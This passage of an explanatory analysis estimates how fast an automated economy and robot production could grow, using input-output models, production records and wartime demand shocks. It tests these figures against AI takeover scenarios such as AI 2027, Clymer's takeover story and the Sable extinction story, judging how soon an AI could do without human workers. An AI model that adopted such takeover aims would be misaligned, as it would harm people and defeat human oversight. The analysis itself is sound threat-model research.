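An invented economy with only two industries shows how the tables yield a growth rate. Suppose steel mills make 100 tonnes of steel a year, and machine shops turn all of it into 100 tonnes of machinery. The mills need 50 tonnes of installed machinery to do this, and the machine shops need 75, so the economy owns 125 tonnes. A tenth of that, 12.5 tonnes, wears out each year. The remaining 87.5 tonnes of new machinery can go into expansion, and

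87.5 ÷ 125 = 0.70 a year.

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by this rate, which comes to almost exactly one year. (A rate of 0.70 doubles output in a year, instead of raising it by 70 per cent, because growth compounds continuously.)

Growth also depends on the mix of industries. If the mills and the machine shops each had half of the 125 tonnes, the shops could make only 83 tonnes of machinery a year. Some of the mills would stand idle, and growth would start at 0.57 a year. Consumption slows growth too. If households took 25 tonnes of the machinery, the original economy would grow at 0.50 a year.

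With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry, and A, D and B are tables of requirements. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that growth at rate g requires. Consumption and foreign trade are zero. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with every output above zero, and its g is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain by reinvesting everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

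Binder applied the equation to 398 American industries and added two more, one making robots and the other running data centres. If plants worked around the clock, as they might in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance, the growth rate would be 0.79 a year and output would double in ten and a half months. At the hours American plants keep now, the rate is 0.56 and doubling takes about 15 months. If no machine ever stopped, output would double in less than seven months.

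All of these figures assume present-day production methods, with robots and computers replacing people. In an economy growing this fast, construction makes up about 20 per cent of output, compared with 5 per cent today, and machinery makes up 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent today.

### What slows it down

Binder tested the result by changing one assumption at a time and then several together. All the rates below are for round-the-clock operation.

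| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Mines and wells need five times as much equipment | 0.50 | 17 months |
| New buildings wait six months, equipment five weeks | 0.66 | 13 months |
| All power from nuclear plants, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
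| All power from solar with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Doubled mining costs and construction delays together | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots have a modest effect because they are cheap compared with the factories around them. At $30 an hour, a robot working nonstop would do about $260,000 of work a year, so a $30,000 robot would repay its cost in six weeks. But the economy takes ten months to double, because robots make up only 1.4 per cent of what it has to build. Binder (2026) later wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. By his own figures, however, that rise would lengthen the doubling time from ten and a half months to eighteen.

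Metal ores get poorer as mines work through the best deposits. The average copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. Binder expects an economy five times the present size to mine ore with 0.25 per cent copper, using twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. At ten times the present size, the ore would contain 0.15 per cent, close to a geological barrier at about 0.1 per cent. Below that barrier, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock crystals instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, the metal a growing economy needs most, is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

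Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold 2,500 to 3,500 billion. The estimate is rough because it depends on a guess that a third of all the oil ever burned went into building what now exists. But even a sizeable error would not change the conclusion that oil could fuel an industrial explosion for only about two doublings. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

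An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more equipment per unit of energy. The solar case in the table is probably optimistic, because it includes only four hours of storage, which is too little to run factories through the night as the calculation assumes. The combined figure of 0.59 a year is also optimistic, because it treats the whole switch away from fossil fuels as a doubling of mining costs. That doubling alone gives 0.70, while a grid of solar panels and batteries gives 0.45 even before construction delays. In the later article, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

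Construction delays matter because machines waiting for a building produce nothing. If every new piece of equipment has to wait L years before it can start work, the growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gL)

where k is the rate without any delay. A wait of six months lowers a rate of 0.79 to 0.59, and a rate of 2 to 1.13, so the same delay costs a fast-growing economy proportionally more. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which would mean an average wait of less than three months, but most factories take one to two years.

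How much people would consume is harder to predict than any of these physical quantities. An economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested only half its output, after two years it would produce less than half as much as its rival.

### Measured and assumed inputs

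The model combines good official data about existing industries with guesses about industries that do not yet exist.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Purchases between industries | Measured, in 2017 |
| Machines and buildings per industry | Measured for about 70 broad industries, then applied to the narrower ones within each |
| Wear | Official estimates based on the age at which firms retire equipment |
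| Unused capacity | Measured by survey in factories; pieced together from other statistics for mines, power and construction |
| Robots | Assumed: a $30,000 body does the work of about four full-time employees |
| Computing | Assumed: a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces 130 workers |
| Materials in a robot | Assumed: a blend of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment |
| Construction delays | Assumed, with the fastest recent projects as a guide |
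| Machines can do every necessary job | Premise |

The measured part holds up reasonably well in other countries. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and treating labour as free. After he excluded Britain and Ireland, whose figures looked unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

Computing is the least certain of the assumed inputs. Binder uses a central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000, so the test with tenfold costs covers only part of the range. In a forum comment posted as djbinder, he agreed that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth severely, though he expected those costs to fall quickly.

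### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The growth rate of 0.79 a year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The real economy has far too many shops, offices and homes, and far too few machine tools, to grow that fast. Binder therefore built another model, with 71 industries, that finds the fastest route from the current mix to the right one while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

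In this model, machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them at the start that redirecting investment has a large effect. Electricity takes much longer because power supply is already a large industry, so other industries have less to spare for it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment per unit of output. Binder concludes that total production would take several years to double. Electricity would double in about four years and again in another two.

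Without construction delays, the first doubling of electricity would take 2.4 years, and it would take at least two years even if the economy reinvested all its output. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, since people are using most of them and a block of flats contains little that a steel mill needs.

These times assume a planner who knows the best route from the start and makes no mistakes. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow, both of which would lengthen the transition. But firms might have automated much of their work before machines could do every job, which would shorten it. Binder mentions both possibilities but quantifies neither, so "about four years" is a central guess between opposing effects that nobody has measured.

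### Older methods and disposable solar panels

Present-day production methods are poorly suited to an economy where labour is free. Binder calculated that the Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, mainly because firms replaced workers with machines. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne of steel, so it would be the better choice if robots made labour cheap.

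He therefore let the model use any of the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 wherever products were similar enough to compare, which was true of 97 of 398 industries. He also removed the offices, canteens and payroll departments that exist only because firms employ people, and allowed for cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Durability is worth little in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy will have grown a billionfold by the time a machine is 30 years old.

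Together these changes give a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Removing offices is the most certain of these changes, and it alone brings the rate to 0.88, including construction delays. The upper end of the range is much less certain because the gains from flimsier equipment and from substituting labour for machines depend on relationships that economists have measured only for small changes in wages and prices.

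To see whether new technology could go further, Binder turned to energy. The energy payback time is how long an energy system needs to produce as much energy as was used to build it. It sets a ceiling on growth, because an economy cannot expand its power supply faster than its power stations can supply the energy to build new ones:

growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

Binder extended the idea to other industries by calculating how long each needs to produce enough of its own product to replace its equipment, counting everything its suppliers use. With today's technology, oil and gas extraction takes longest, at about 40 days. Electricity takes 30 days and machine tools 29, so energy is the slowest sector, but only by a small margin. In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, electricity takes 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry, which caps growth at 0.64 a year however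 good the robots are.

Much of the energy used to make a modern solar panel goes into glass and metal that have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a system that would last one year. It is a plastic film, with a light-absorbing layer one micrometre thick, that machines would unroll over the ground and staple down. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so the film alone would generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day.

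Batteries for the night and a power line 1,000 kilometres long raise the payback time to 10.4 days. The factories that make all this equipment need energy too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have had little time to repay it, so their share of the cost rises with the growth rate:

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

Here g is the growth rate per day. The solution is about 0.054, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. This rises to 16 days when Binder includes the time needed to process materials and build the factories. Across his four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

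Nobody has built such a system. The films use perovskites, a class of crystals that manufacturers have not yet produced on a large scale for solar power. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Binder developed the design with help from Claude, an AI model, which also estimated the size of the factories. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings from today's energy use, unless engineers found other sources or changed the design.

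Even if the design worked, it would show only that energy need not prevent an economy from doubling in weeks. Other industries would then limit growth. In Binder's model of the present economy, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel become the bottleneck. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does, but he has not estimated how fast an advanced version of those industries could double.

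### Objections

Chip production is the most likely place for a hidden bottleneck. Readers of the series suggested that output of the most advanced chips might not double every year, however much was spent, because the work is complex and the machinery takes a long time to make. Binder replied (as djbinder) that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a larger industry could make up for long delivery times. He also admitted that he had not looked into the question in detail, and that the model could hide a chip shortage inside a larger sector.

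Input-output tables record averages, and Binder's method assumes that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output. The tables also group the most advanced processors with the cheap chips in washing machines. If a single firm makes an essential machine and needs years to train people or suppliers to make more of them, a shortage of that machine could delay everything else, even if it is a small entry in the tables. The published model cannot show whether such a bottleneck exists, though better data could.

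Another objection is that calculating the fastest possible growth does not predict what people will choose to do. Vasco Grilo made this point when sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder answers such doubts by pointing to competition, arguing that if one American state or one country banned the robots, another would allow them and grow rich. He may well be right, but this is a political forecast, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

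The whole series also takes full automation as its premise. Binder argues that a few stubborn jobs would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. The arithmetic is correct if the freed workers can do the remaining task. Twenty times as many people could probably carry boxes, but it would take years to train twenty times as many people to repair chip-making equipment. (Whether machines can take over manual work at all is a separate dispute, which Binder addresses in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.)

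Economists' forecasts look quite different. Binder reports that a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which held AI's abilities at roughly their 2023 level, put AI's contribution to American output at about 1 per cent over a decade. This barely conflicts with Binder's forecast, because the two start from opposite premises about what AI will be able to do. They also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product, because prices would change radically if machines made everything.

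In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, explains why standard growth theory allows it. Output depends on labour, equipment and ideas. If AI can supply labour, all three can expand along with the economy. Because better ideas make every worker and machine more productive, doubling all three more than doubles output, so growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this strong but not conclusive evidence, since other bottlenecks might be holding growth down.

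The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* counters with evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, so each new idea takes more effort. This is a serious problem for any forecast that relies on AI research to speed up growth, but it barely affects Binder's main result, which assumes no new ideas. Factories that only copy themselves with existing methods would double at a steady pace for as long as materials and energy lasted.

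### Stories that need a robot economy within months

A thousandfold expansion would take nearly nine years at Binder's main growth rate of 0.79 a year, and between three and a half and seven years with his improved methods. It would take about five months only if every industry could double as fast as the disposable solar power system, which would need new technology throughout the economy. A scenario that needs this much growth within months is therefore several years too fast for production methods that have worked at scale, even if the growth starts after machines can do every job.

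Physical bottlenecks constrain a catastrophe scenario less if it needs less growth. An AI system that wanted a few hundred thousand robots could convert existing factories without waiting for the economy to double. Joshua Clymer's takeover story takes two years, and in Binder's transition model, electricity supply could not double in that time. Any part of the story that needs less than twice today's electricity can still happen on time.

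*AI 2027* is a closer match to Binder's main result. Its robot zones double in about a year without outside trade, but they approach that pace within a year or so of superintelligence, while his economy first spends several years rebuilding itself. Doubling annually for two years would also make the zones only four times larger, so a robot economy that covers large parts of the ocean by early 2030 must start very large or double much faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues could answer that superintelligence would invent better technology, which Binder deliberately leaves out of his main result. They and Binder would then disagree about how quickly new designs could become working factories.

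A slow start to the robot economy matters most for extinction stories in which machines have to replace people. In the Sable story, roughly 800 million people die and androids replace the workers among them. Binder's transition model has only about 20 million robots four years after full automation. The model includes only as many robots as growth requires, so a determined planner could make more. But for years, an AI system would probably still need most of the people who run its power stations and chip plants.

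## Production records: how fast robots could be built

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast robot output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that demand was almost unlimited and money was no obstacle. Binder's model does not show how many robots factories could make under such demand. Denain and Rivière base their estimates first on production records and then on what it takes to build factories and parts.

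### What factories make now

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred machines a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, because today's models can do little useful work. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, because customers use quadrupeds to inspect and guard sites, and Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600.

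If the humanoid trend lasted until 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year, a projection that Denain and Rivière consider highly speculative. For older types of robot, they project 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots in 2031, but the doubling times in the table give only about 73 million and 108 million. This mismatch doesn't affect their humanoid estimates.

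Humanoid robot output has kept growing fast in 2026, but counts for the first half of the year differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 shipments worldwide. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and a third firm counted 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Chinese industry bodies report far more. One alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the head of another body put the Chinese total above 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

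That last figure is hard to reconcile with the makers' own records. AgiBot and Unitree ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, by Counterpoint's count. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) gives Unitree's total as of 12 August. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 by September. Together, the two firms had therefore built fewer than 40,000 humanoids in their whole histories. The industry body may be counting machines that others leave out, such as humanoid torsos on wheels.

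Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 robots to be shipped in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments double about every seven months, a little slower than Epoch AI's trend. What the robots are used for has barely changed. Over 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13 per cent to factories and 5 per cent to warehouses. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, but "commercial" may well include robots rented for shows.

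Announced capacity is a poor guide to output. According to Patsnap, a patent-data company, a Chinese production line run by Leju Robotics and a partner has assembled one humanoid every 30 minutes since late March. At that speed, a line running nonstop would take about two weeks to build the 650 humanoids that Leju shipped in the first half of the year, by Counterpoint's count. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week by September, but that the hands broke and suppliers could not keep up. Tesla's new line in California has a target of a million a year. Elon Musk expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

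### Wars and other demand shocks

None of these records shows what would happen if robots suddenly became useful, so Denain and Rivière look at demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in demand that speed up production. For each shock, they compare the factor by which output grew each year before and after.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
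| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

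Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range leaves out two rows of their table, rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Rubber can reasonably be set aside because the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. The drone row is odder, because it shows world output growing only 1.32-fold a year, yet they also describe wartime production rising from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. Production in one place can grow much faster than the worldwide average.

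For quadrupeds, for example, a doubling time of ten months means that output grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold growth, or a doubling every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives just over 5-fold growth, or a doubling every five months.

For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock arrives. The 2026 figures fit this well. Counterpoint's forecast implies a rate of about 56,000 a year in the second half of 2026, and nine-month doublings from there would lead to roughly 180,000 by the end of 2027. After three years of shock-driven growth, the method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The lower figure requires

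10,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 50, and log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings in 36 months,

or one doubling every six to seven months. That is close to the present humanoid trend, which the same authors call anomalous, except that it would have to continue from a base more than ten times larger.

The upper figure is harder to defend. A nine-month doubling time means 2.5-fold growth a year, and multiplying that by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold, faster than anything in the table. Applying the wartime growth rates directly gives a more cautious range. In three years, production would grow from 200,000 humanoids a year to 1.4 million at the rate of Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at the rate of American fighter planes and 18 million at the rate of American tanks.

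Denain and Rivière don't know whether their comparisons are too optimistic or too pessimistic. A machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to the companies making it than any product in the table, so those companies would try harder to remove obstacles. But a wartime government can order car makers to build tanks, and market demand can't force companies to switch production in that way.

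### Factories, gears and magnets

The first new factories would take most of a year to open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China with an unlimited budget, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker, at six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles.

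If construction took most of 2028, the fiftyfold increase to 10 million would have to happen in about two years, which means doubling every four months.

The buildings would not be exceptionally large. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, most without advanced skills. However, the floor area estimate rests on a guess that RoboFab, a factory that the American company Agility designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year, will reach 60 per cent of that target. At the time of the study, RoboFab made between 150 and 500 a year. At that output per square foot, 10 million humanoids a year would require at least twelve times the estimated floor area.

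Parts are a more serious limit, and the scarcest are reducers, the gearing between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that carries the load in joints such as the thigh. A basic humanoid needs six, so

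3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

The same calculation for other parts gives these ceilings:

| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors; precise position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
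| Lead screws; ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, bearings, batteries, wiring and chip-sized motion sensors would not limit production. For example, factories make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than a thousandth of them.

The ceilings assume that robot makers could buy the entire world supply, so the real limits are lower. Better hands would lower them further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière suggest that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers in a robot. If all the extra reducers were strain-wave, the ceiling set by their supply would fall from a million humanoids a year to about 200,000.

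But more investment can widen these bottlenecks. Reducers need micrometre precision, not the nanometre precision of chip-making, and can be made without clean rooms. Existing plans would double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* supports the general diagnosis, describing the suppliers of many critical parts as still at an early stage for large-scale production.

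The published tables do not list magnets. Powerful, compact motors usually contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Export controls affect who can build robots more than how many the world can build, because most humanoids are already Chinese (78 per cent by IDC's count and 97 per cent by the count in TechNode). For an American robot programme, magnets could become the bottleneck before gears do. Motors without rare earths might avoid this bottleneck, and Patsnap finds that appliance makers such as Gree, LG and Midea dominate the patents on them.

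Putting factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière estimate the following yearly rates for the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

| Type | Clearly or readily achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

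Commercial forecasts are much lower, since they assume ordinary market growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Such forecasts have proved both too high and too low, even over a few months. Bank of America's figure for 2026 was 90,000, well above what Counterpoint now expects. TrendForce forecast that China's output would grow by up to 94 per cent in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, but world shipments then nearly quadrupled in the first half of the year.

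### The million robots a month in *AI 2027*

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. In the other ending, where people keep control of AI, production is on course to reach that rate by mid-2028. Superintelligence arrives around the start of 2028 in both endings, so the demand shock comes at almost the same time as in Epoch AI's example, and the scenario can be compared directly with that example.

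A million a month is 12 million a year. If all of them were humanoids, output would have to grow 60-fold from 200,000 in a single year, doubling every two months. At slower rates, it would reach 12 million on these dates:

| Growth of humanoid output after 2027 | Yearly growth | Reaches 12 million a year | Delay after the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock, doubling every nine months | 2.5× | mid-2032 | 3½ years |
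| As American fighter planes | 2.8× | end of 2031 | 3 years |
| Epoch AI's lower acceleration | 3.5× | spring 2031 | 2¼ years |
| As American tanks | 4.5× | autumn 2030 | 1¾ years |
| Epoch AI's upper acceleration | 5.5× | spring 2030 | nearly 1½ years |

For the ending with the mid-2028 date, each delay is six months longer. These rates leave out the wait for factories and reducers. When that wait is included, 12 million is just above the range Denain and Rivière call plausible for the end of 2030, so the story is at least two years early. The story would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times present output. Denain and Rivière think an increase that large is possible in three years, but the story leaves only one year for it.

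The result changes a great deal if most of the robots are not humanoids. According to a note to the more hopeful ending, the million includes every new kind of robot, such as self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and many are immobile machine tools. If only one in ten were a humanoid, humanoid output would need to reach 1.2 million a year. At Epoch AI's two accelerations, and again ignoring the wait for factories, it would reach that level between January and June 2029, at most about five months later than in the story. This would still take more than twice the world's present output of planetary reducers. If ordinary drones counted, the story's date would be too late instead of too early, because the world already made 1.3 million drones a month in 2025.

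*AI 2027* also estimates what car factories could contribute. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. This assumes one robot for each car, which agrees well with Epoch AI's finding that robot and car factories need similar floor space per machine. That output also matches the case in which one robot in ten is a humanoid. The other 900,000 machines a month would have to come from other factories, which *AI 2027* doesn't identify.

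Delaying the whole scenario does not remove the problem. Its authors have said that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, with their median dates somewhat later, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that progress was behind the scenario. A later shock would start from a larger industry, and if it came at the end of 2028, humanoid output might be 500,000 a year. Reaching 12 million would still take 1.9 to 2.5 years at Epoch AI's accelerations, instead of one.

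Kokotajlo and colleagues know that they are describing a faster factory conversion than any on record. They guess that superintelligent managers could make conversion about five times faster than it was in the Second World War. American fighter production doubled about every eight months during that war. At five times that speed, robot production would double every seven weeks, slightly faster than the scenario needs to meet its date. The disagreement with Epoch AI is therefore about whether better management could speed up factory conversion that much.

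They argue that AI systems could direct every worker by phone and track every delivery with every supplier at once. They also cite Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time, though they treat his remark with great scepticism. A data centre is also a weak comparison, because its builders install chips that somebody else has already made. Managers who never made a mistake could remove the delays caused by missing parts and bad planning, which may be most of the delay in an ordinary project. But they would still have to wait for gear-cutting machines, and then for those machines to cut 24 times as many gears.

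### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a much larger number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* by comparing the weights of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories could produce half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make about 850 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might happen in under five years.

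Weight is a poor measure of manufacturing effort, because a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car does. Epoch AI compares floor space instead. At one robot per car, converting every car factory in the world would yield some 80 to 90 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. That is still seven times the rate in *AI 2027*, so factory space is not the reason the scenario's timeline is early.

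The supply of parts makes Todd's number even harder to reach. Building a billion basic humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present annual output. Reaching that level five years from now would require production to double eleven times, or once every five and a half months. Todd acknowledges that a particular part might become the bottleneck, and offers the estimate only as an order of magnitude.

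Building a billion robots a year would require the world to roughly double its battery output. Todd puts a robot's power use at 0.3 kilowatts, so a battery that lasted an eight-hour shift would hold 2.4 kilowatt-hours. A billion of these batteries would hold 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than all the batteries the world now makes in a year, and cars and phones need batteries too. Some readers of the estimate feared that batteries would be a bigger obstacle, with one suggesting that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production. A tenfold increase would give every robot enough charge to run for nearly three days. Ten million robots a year would need about 1 per cent of present battery output.

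Todd also considers the case in which car factories cannot be converted. Increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would then take about 17 years if output doubled every year. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past industrial expansions, which would shorten the 17 years to between 20 months and eight and a half years. Most of the uncertainty in this forecast, as in *AI 2027*, comes from the guessed speedup.

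### Better managers and robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers, engineers and workers run the whole expansion. They also leave out robots that build robots, though they expect such robots to shorten their dates after the first few waves of production. Both choices make their estimates too slow for a world with superintelligence. For instance, the estimates don't include the tenfold rise in output that Forethought expects from AI directing human workers.

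Robot workers would probably speed up production in the early years less than one might expect, because the human workers they would replace are not in short supply. Building and running the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take at most about 160,000 people, and car makers already employ many people with suitable skills. Robots would help more in the supply chain, if they were dexterous enough, by keeping gear and machine-tool plants running through the night and building new plants. The effect would grow with the number of robots. Once robots had taken over the whole supply chain, growth would depend on how fast the wider economy could copy itself, which Binder's model estimates.

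AI managers could help from the first day. If they eliminated the entire year that Denain and Rivière allow for opening factories and easing parts shortages, production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2029 instead of 2030. The forecast in *AI 2027* would then be about one year early instead of two, and closing the remaining gap would require faster growth in the supply of parts.

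AI engineers might shrink that gap by changing the robot's design. If each robot needed half as many planetary and cycloidal reducers, the same gear factories could supply twice as many robots. Software can also make up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière point to Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose machines do precise work with plain grippers instead of fingers, and many warehouse and factory jobs don't require a full hand. A design without any precision reducers would remove the 500,000 ceiling, but another part would then limit production. The next-lowest ceilings in the table are 1.25 million humanoids a year, only two and a half times as many.

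### Drones

Drones avoid most of these delays. The world already makes a thousand times as many drones as humanoids, and the workshops that supplied the Ukraine war showed that production can grow before anyone builds a large factory. According to Denain and Rivière, propellers are the part most likely to run short, though chips might too. Propellers are far easier to mass-produce than precision gears. Their cautious estimate for the end of 2030 is 100 to 200 million drones a year, which is 6 to 12 times the output of 2025.

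Production records therefore constrain drone scenarios least. An arms build-up like the one in *AI 2027* could begin with machines that factories already make by the million, and its pace would depend more on designs, explosives, software and military decisions than on the number of airframes. But drones cannot repair turbines or run chip plants, so replacing the human workforce would still have to wait for robots with arms and hands.

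## Chips and electricity: what measured growth implies for runaway AI progress

Slow robot production would not hold back an AI system that did all its work through computers, as the one in *AI 2027* mostly does while it gains control. But such a system would still need chips and electricity, and researchers have measured the supply of both far more closely than the supply of robots.

AI researchers call processing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. Compute limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies of it can run at once. It also limits research, because researchers have to test new ideas by training models. Epoch AI describes compute as essential for both these experiments and large training runs. A shortage of chips or power could therefore slow an intelligence explosion even if the AI systems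 doing the research were brilliant.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, checked in 2026

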